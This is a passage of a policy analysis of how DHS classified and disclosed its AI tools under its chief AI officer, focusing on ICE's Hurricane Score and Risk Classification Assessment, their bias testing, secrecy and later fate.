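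Just Security is less persuasive in claiming that any use of AI in immigration affects rights. That standard would require a full impact assessment for the photo check. Just Security also objected to Hysen's treatment of a chatbot-style tool for training refugee officers, because it could teach them biased habits. The concern is reasonable, but OMB's definition required a tool to inform a decision about a specific person, and this one did not. The complaint is really about OMB's rule, which Hysen had to apply.

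One of the disputed tools was a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing and DHS had ruled not rights-impacting. Just Security warned that agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines to migrants. By July 2026, DHS listed what seems to be the same tool as high-impact and disclosed that ICE had been using it since June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

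Hysen's post does not answer Just Security's complaint about CBP's disclosures. CBP gave the same statement for every rights- or safety-impacting system without an extension, saying that it had tested the system and dealt with the risks but that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". These systems made up a third of the department's deployed rights- or safety-impacting cases. One was CBP One, a phone app for asylum seekers. Its widely reported faults included trouble recognizing darker-skinned faces. DHS had published extensive details of the app's AI only months earlier, so it is hard to believe that everything about its risks was too sensitive to disclose.

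Just Security also complained that the inventory did not explain the extensions. Hysen had given the general reason in his post, but he had not said why each tool was important enough to keep using in the meantime.

### The inventories after Hysen

DHS revised the 2024 inventory in July 2025 and kept the old rights- and safety-impacting labels, according to GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*. It switched to the "high-impact" label in the 2025 inventory, published on January 28, 2026. The new list had 238 entries, of which 205 were active, nearly 37% more than in July. ICE added 25 entries, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

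Law enforcement was the most common purpose, with 86 entries, or 36% of the total. CBP had 49 of these and ICE 29. DHS classed 35 of the 86 as high-impact.

DHS classed 51 of the active cases as high-impact and ruled out another 46 that fell into categories presumed to be high-impact. The high-impact share was about 25%, the same as the share Hysen had classed as rights- or safety-impacting a year earlier. But the share ruled out rose from 17% to 22%, even though OMB had narrowed the presumption in the meantime.

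One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps ICE officers find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produced standardized addresses, which were not a principal basis for a decision. This resembles Hysen's argument about the towers and has the same weakness, since an address can determine whose door officers knock on. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classifications and the lack of listed safeguards were "jarring to see".

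ICE and CBP had also been using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, since May 2025. DHS classed it as high-impact, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up an appeal process. M-24-10 would have required the assessment before ICE began using the app, but the new memo gave ICE until April 2026.

DHS filled in most of the missing safeguards in an update that July, about three months after the deadline. CBP also stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travelers as high-impact and deleted the risk information it had previously published. Critics could read and challenge Hysen's explanations, but CBP gave none for this change.

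## Two immigration tools: the Hurricane Score and the Risk Classification Assessment

In September 2024, 142 organizations asked Mayorkas to cancel or suspend any AI used for immigration enforcement or casework that would not comply with federal rules by December 1. The signers of *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (2024), who included digital rights groups, labor unions, churches and legal aid offices, sent Hysen a copy and urged him not to issue waivers for tools used in critical immigration decisions. The count of 142 comes from *Reining in AI Surveillance*, a page by Just Futures Law, the immigrant rights group that organized the campaign.

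The campaign drew on Mijente and Just Futures Law's *Automating Deportation* (2024), which called two ICE tools, the Hurricane Score and the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), "seemingly AI-powered". The word "seemingly" was reasonable because DHS had published almost nothing about how either tool worked.

In an October letter to Just Futures Law, Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score informed officers' decisions but did not make them, and that officials could waive the federal requirements for certain uses, according to *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024). By then Just Futures Law and two other groups had sued for DHS's records on AI. In November 106 organizations wrote to OMB asking it to refuse DHS any extensions, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that signed the letter. OMB granted five extensions,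 none of them for the Hurricane Score or the RCA, and Hysen issued no waivers.

Hysen discussed both tools again in his December post for DHS, which also described the department's contact with civil society. Civil rights groups had met Mayorkas in July and visited the department's face recognition test site in October, and Hysen promised further meetings at least quarterly. He said this dialogue helped DHS meet its duty to consult affected communities. It probably did, but meeting with national advocacy groups is a weak substitute for asking people under ICE monitoring how the score has affected them.

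Three days after the post, 13 members of Congress wrote to Mayorkas, Young and Hysen. They repeated the call to suspend noncompliant AI and asked how often immigration officers rejected an AI tool's assessment (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024). The answer would have shown whether human review changed anything, but DHS does not appear to have published one.

### How the Hurricane Score works

ICE releases some people while their immigration cases are pending, on condition that they check in through a phone app, a GPS tracker or other technology. Nearly 200,000 people were in this program, Alternatives to Detention, in late 2024. The Hurricane Score estimates the risk that a person in the program will abscond, meaning stop complying and drop out of contact. It runs from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk.

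ICE built the model itself and started using it in February 2019. DHS's *Hurricane Score*, the tool's entry in the 2025 inventory, describes it as a "quasi-binomial" model. This type of model is closely related to logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. ICE trained it on closed cases from the program, so its predictions are based on which characteristics were associated with absconding in the past. Hysen named three of the inputs: how many violations a person has, how long they have been in the program, and whether they have a travel document. The 2025 entry also lists age and sex or gender.

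Officers review each case periodically and decide whether to tighten or loosen the monitoring. They may consult the score, which under ICE policy is one of many inputs. Paromita Shah, who runs Just Futures Law, told Parvini and colleagues that people scored as flight risks were more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a legal defense. Her objection applies more to the RCA, because the Hurricane Score is used for people ICE has already released. But a bad score could lead to closer tracking, and New America pointed out that nobody outside ICE knows how heavily officers weigh the score.

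### The bias test

Hysen classified the score as rights-impacting, so ICE had to make it comply with M-24-10 by December 1 or shut it down. The department-wide review covered the tool's purpose, benefits, risks, data and test results, and the training of its users. The reviewers found that ICE, which had by then used the score for more than five years, was not testing the output for bias well enough.

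Hysen's team then worked with ICE on a new test. They compared people's scores with whether those people had absconded, and checked whether the score's accuracy varied "meaningfully" by age, gender or nation of origin. Hysen reported that the score "does not exhibit demographic bias" and concluded that it met every requirement in M-24-10. ICE agreed to keep running the test.

This is the clearest case of Hysen's office making a component do something it had not been doing. It is hard to evaluate because he published only the conclusion, without the number of cases, the dates they covered, the score's accuracy overall or for any group, or how large a difference would have counted as meaningful. With a small sample, a test could easily miss a real difference between, say, people from two Central American countries.

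The choice of measure also matters, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of errors. Suppose it is right about 80 out of 100 people in each group. If all 20 errors in the first group are high scores for people who would have complied, and all 20 in the second are low scores for people who then absconded, only the first group faces needless surveillance. To rule this out, Hysen would have had to compare the groups' false alarms separately from overall accuracy, and he did not say whether his team had done so.

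Just Security noted that the 2024 inventory listed two risks besides bias between groups: high scores for people unlikely to abscond, and training data that did not represent the people being scored. DHS said only that it dealt with these "if necessary" through error analysis and monitoring. A model that is equally unreliable for everyone would pass a bias test but still be a poor reason to put someone under closer watch.

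Another possible problem, which came up later, was that the model took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026). Someone under intensive supervision was more likely to get a high score, which could justify keeping the supervision intensive. A comparison by age, gender and nationality would not reveal this feedback loop. Officers could break it by judging each case afresh, but they would have to know that the score partly reflected their own earlier decisions.

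### Why the RCA did not count as AI

ICE uses the RCA earlier, when it has arrested someone and must decide whether to hold them. The tool rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight based on their criminal history, community ties and special vulnerabilities, such as illness or pregnancy. It then recommends what to do. An officer considers the recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision.

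The RCA appears to be the more consequential of the two tools, and M-24-10 listed detention risk assessments among the uses presumed to be rights-impacting. But the list covered only AI, and Young's definition of AI excluded systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Hysen concluded that the RCA was not AI because it automated a paper form using ICE's existing rules and did not learn from data. DHS therefore left it out of the inventory, and none of the minimum practices applied.

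The best outside evidence supports Hysen's factual account. In *Punishing with Impunity*, Koulish and Evans (2021) studied the tool using records they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They describe more than 100 factors and a points system that officials wrote by hand, not one that an algorithm learned from data. In the first version, a criminal charge or conviction earned between two and seven points depending on its severity, with further points for other offenses or alleged gang membership. A total of 12 or more meant a high risk to public safety. Drunk driving was officially a low-severity offense, but ICE chose to give it a special score of seven, the same as homicide.

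The Hurricane Score is AI because its weights come from a fairly simple statistical model fitted to old cases. Officials chose the RCA's weights themselves, so it is not AI. Hysen therefore read the memo correctly, though the distinction makes very little difference to the person in custody.

It is sensible to treat written rules differently from learned models, which may be opaque even to their developers, as long as people can see the rules and argue with them. Koulish and Evans found that ICE did not show the RCA's results to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge. The scoring rules were released only after litigation. Amy Belsher of the New York Civil Liberties Union, which sued over the tool, told The Intercept (2020) that ICE had no internal process for challenging either the recommendation or the decision.

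### How ICE used the RCA

The Obama administration introduced the RCA in 2012 to reduce unnecessary detention. Koulish and Evans counted 19 changes that ICE made to the algorithm between then and 2016. It originally had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain with bond, release, or leave the decision to the supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and suspended the release option in 2017. By 2019, ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, regardless of risk.

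In the researchers' largest dataset, of 454,891 cases, ICE held 81% of people without bond and released 8%. Congress had made detention mandatory for some of these people, so the tool did not cause all of the detentions. But ICE also detained almost two-thirds of the people it had identified as especially vulnerable.

Human review made the RCA harsher, although officials usually present human oversight as protection against harsh automated decisions. Officers increasingly overrode the tool's recommendations for release or bond. Headquarters treated the rate of disagreement as a main measure of how well the RCA was working, then adjusted the algorithm to match what officers preferred.

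These findings end in 2019, and ICE may have changed the rules again before Hysen reviewed the tool. He did not say whether ICE had restored the release option, which is probably the most important fact about the tool. He wrote that the RCA remained under "rigorous oversight" through the department's IT, privacy and civil rights policies, but not whether anyone had tested its recommendations for bias.

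He could also have ordered ICE to apply the minimum practices anyway, as he did with CBP's surveillance towers because of public interest in them. He acknowledged similar interest in the RCA, and the case for an order was stronger because the tool recommended whether to detain people. He did not explain why he treated the two differently.

### Comparing the score with the towers

Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score was rights-impacting "because it is one (of many) factors" in officers' decisions. Taken literally, that reasoning would also apply to the towers, since an alert is one factor in an agent's decision to pursue someone and may at first be nearly the only one. Human review doesn't distinguish the two either, because a person reviews the output of both.

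A better candidate is the difference between predicting what a person will do and detecting that a person is there, which his caveat about smuggling groups also suggests. This difference fits the part of M-24-10's definition that refers to decisions about "a specific individual", because the score is assigned to a named person with a case file, while the tower detects an unidentified person in the desert.

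But M-24-10's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting also included license plate readers and the monitoring of places, both of which mostly detect things rather than make predictions. Hysen put CBP's body scanner among the rights- or safety-impacting systems. He may have done so on safety grounds, since weapons detection was on the safety list, or because detecting a possible weapon leads directly to a pat-down. If the second reason is right, the test was how directly an output led to action, and a tower alert should rank above a score that officers weigh with many other things.

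Each of Hysen's two rulings is therefore defensible on its own, but he never stated a standard that supports both. The ruling on the score is sounder. It treats an output as important if it can change a decision, even when officers have other information. The same approach would have included the towers.

### Just Futures Law's reading of the inventory

Writing for Just Futures Law in April 2025, Shah said that publishing the inventory was the only one of a long list of Biden-era requirements that DHS had met. Hysen, by contrast, had counted 24 of the 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting systems as fully compliant.

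Shah's claim goes too far, because the Hurricane Score review found and addressed a weakness under a requirement other than disclosure. But DHS's finding that its own tool complied could still leave out a lot. Shah found that DHS would not tell people or their lawyers about the score. Hysen may have thought that M-24-10's duty to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions did not apply because officers made the decisions, but he didn't say so when he declared the tool fully compliant.

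Records from the lawsuit support the group's earlier complaints about secrecy. According to Mackler, the records show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Hysen's staff had not yet searched for missing systems, so the gap is stronger evidence about the inventory he set out to fix than about the one he later published.

By the end of 2024, DHS had retired Asylum Text Analytics, which USCIS used to look for signs of fraud in asylum applications, and a model that predicted approval of Form I-539, the application to extend or change a temporary visa status. Shah credited pressure from civil rights groups for the closure of some programs. She had worried that the asylum tool would wrongly flag people with limited English, who make up most asylum applicants.

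It is less certain that the asylum tool is gone. In August 2026, Mackler described it in the present tense, as a system that flags applications and tracks the lawyers and preparers behind them. She relies partly on the lawsuit records, which may predate the retirement. They show that USCIS expanded the tool nationally before it had an approved privacy assessment, and did not tell applicants when the tool flagged them. The "retired" label alone does not establish that the tool is out of use, because DHS also gave that label to some systems it had reclassified as not AI.

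### Both tools since Hysen left

ICE kept the Hurricane Score for at least another year. In the 2025 inventory, DHS classed it as high-impact and reported that it had been tested, assessed and monitored, with the chief AI officer as the independent reviewer. DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to stricter monitoring if officers relied on it too much. It offered no appeal, saying that law, government guidance or "operational limitations" ruled one out.

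In July 2026 DHS listed the score as retired. FedScoop quoted Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, who guessed that the score had not helped ICE in the way the agency intended. DHS does not appear to have said why it retired the score, or what officers now use instead.

Even less is known about the RCA. Shah wrote in April 2025 that DHS had kept it. But the department does not count it as AI, so the yearly inventories do not show whether ICE still uses it, how its rules have changed, or whether it can recommend release.
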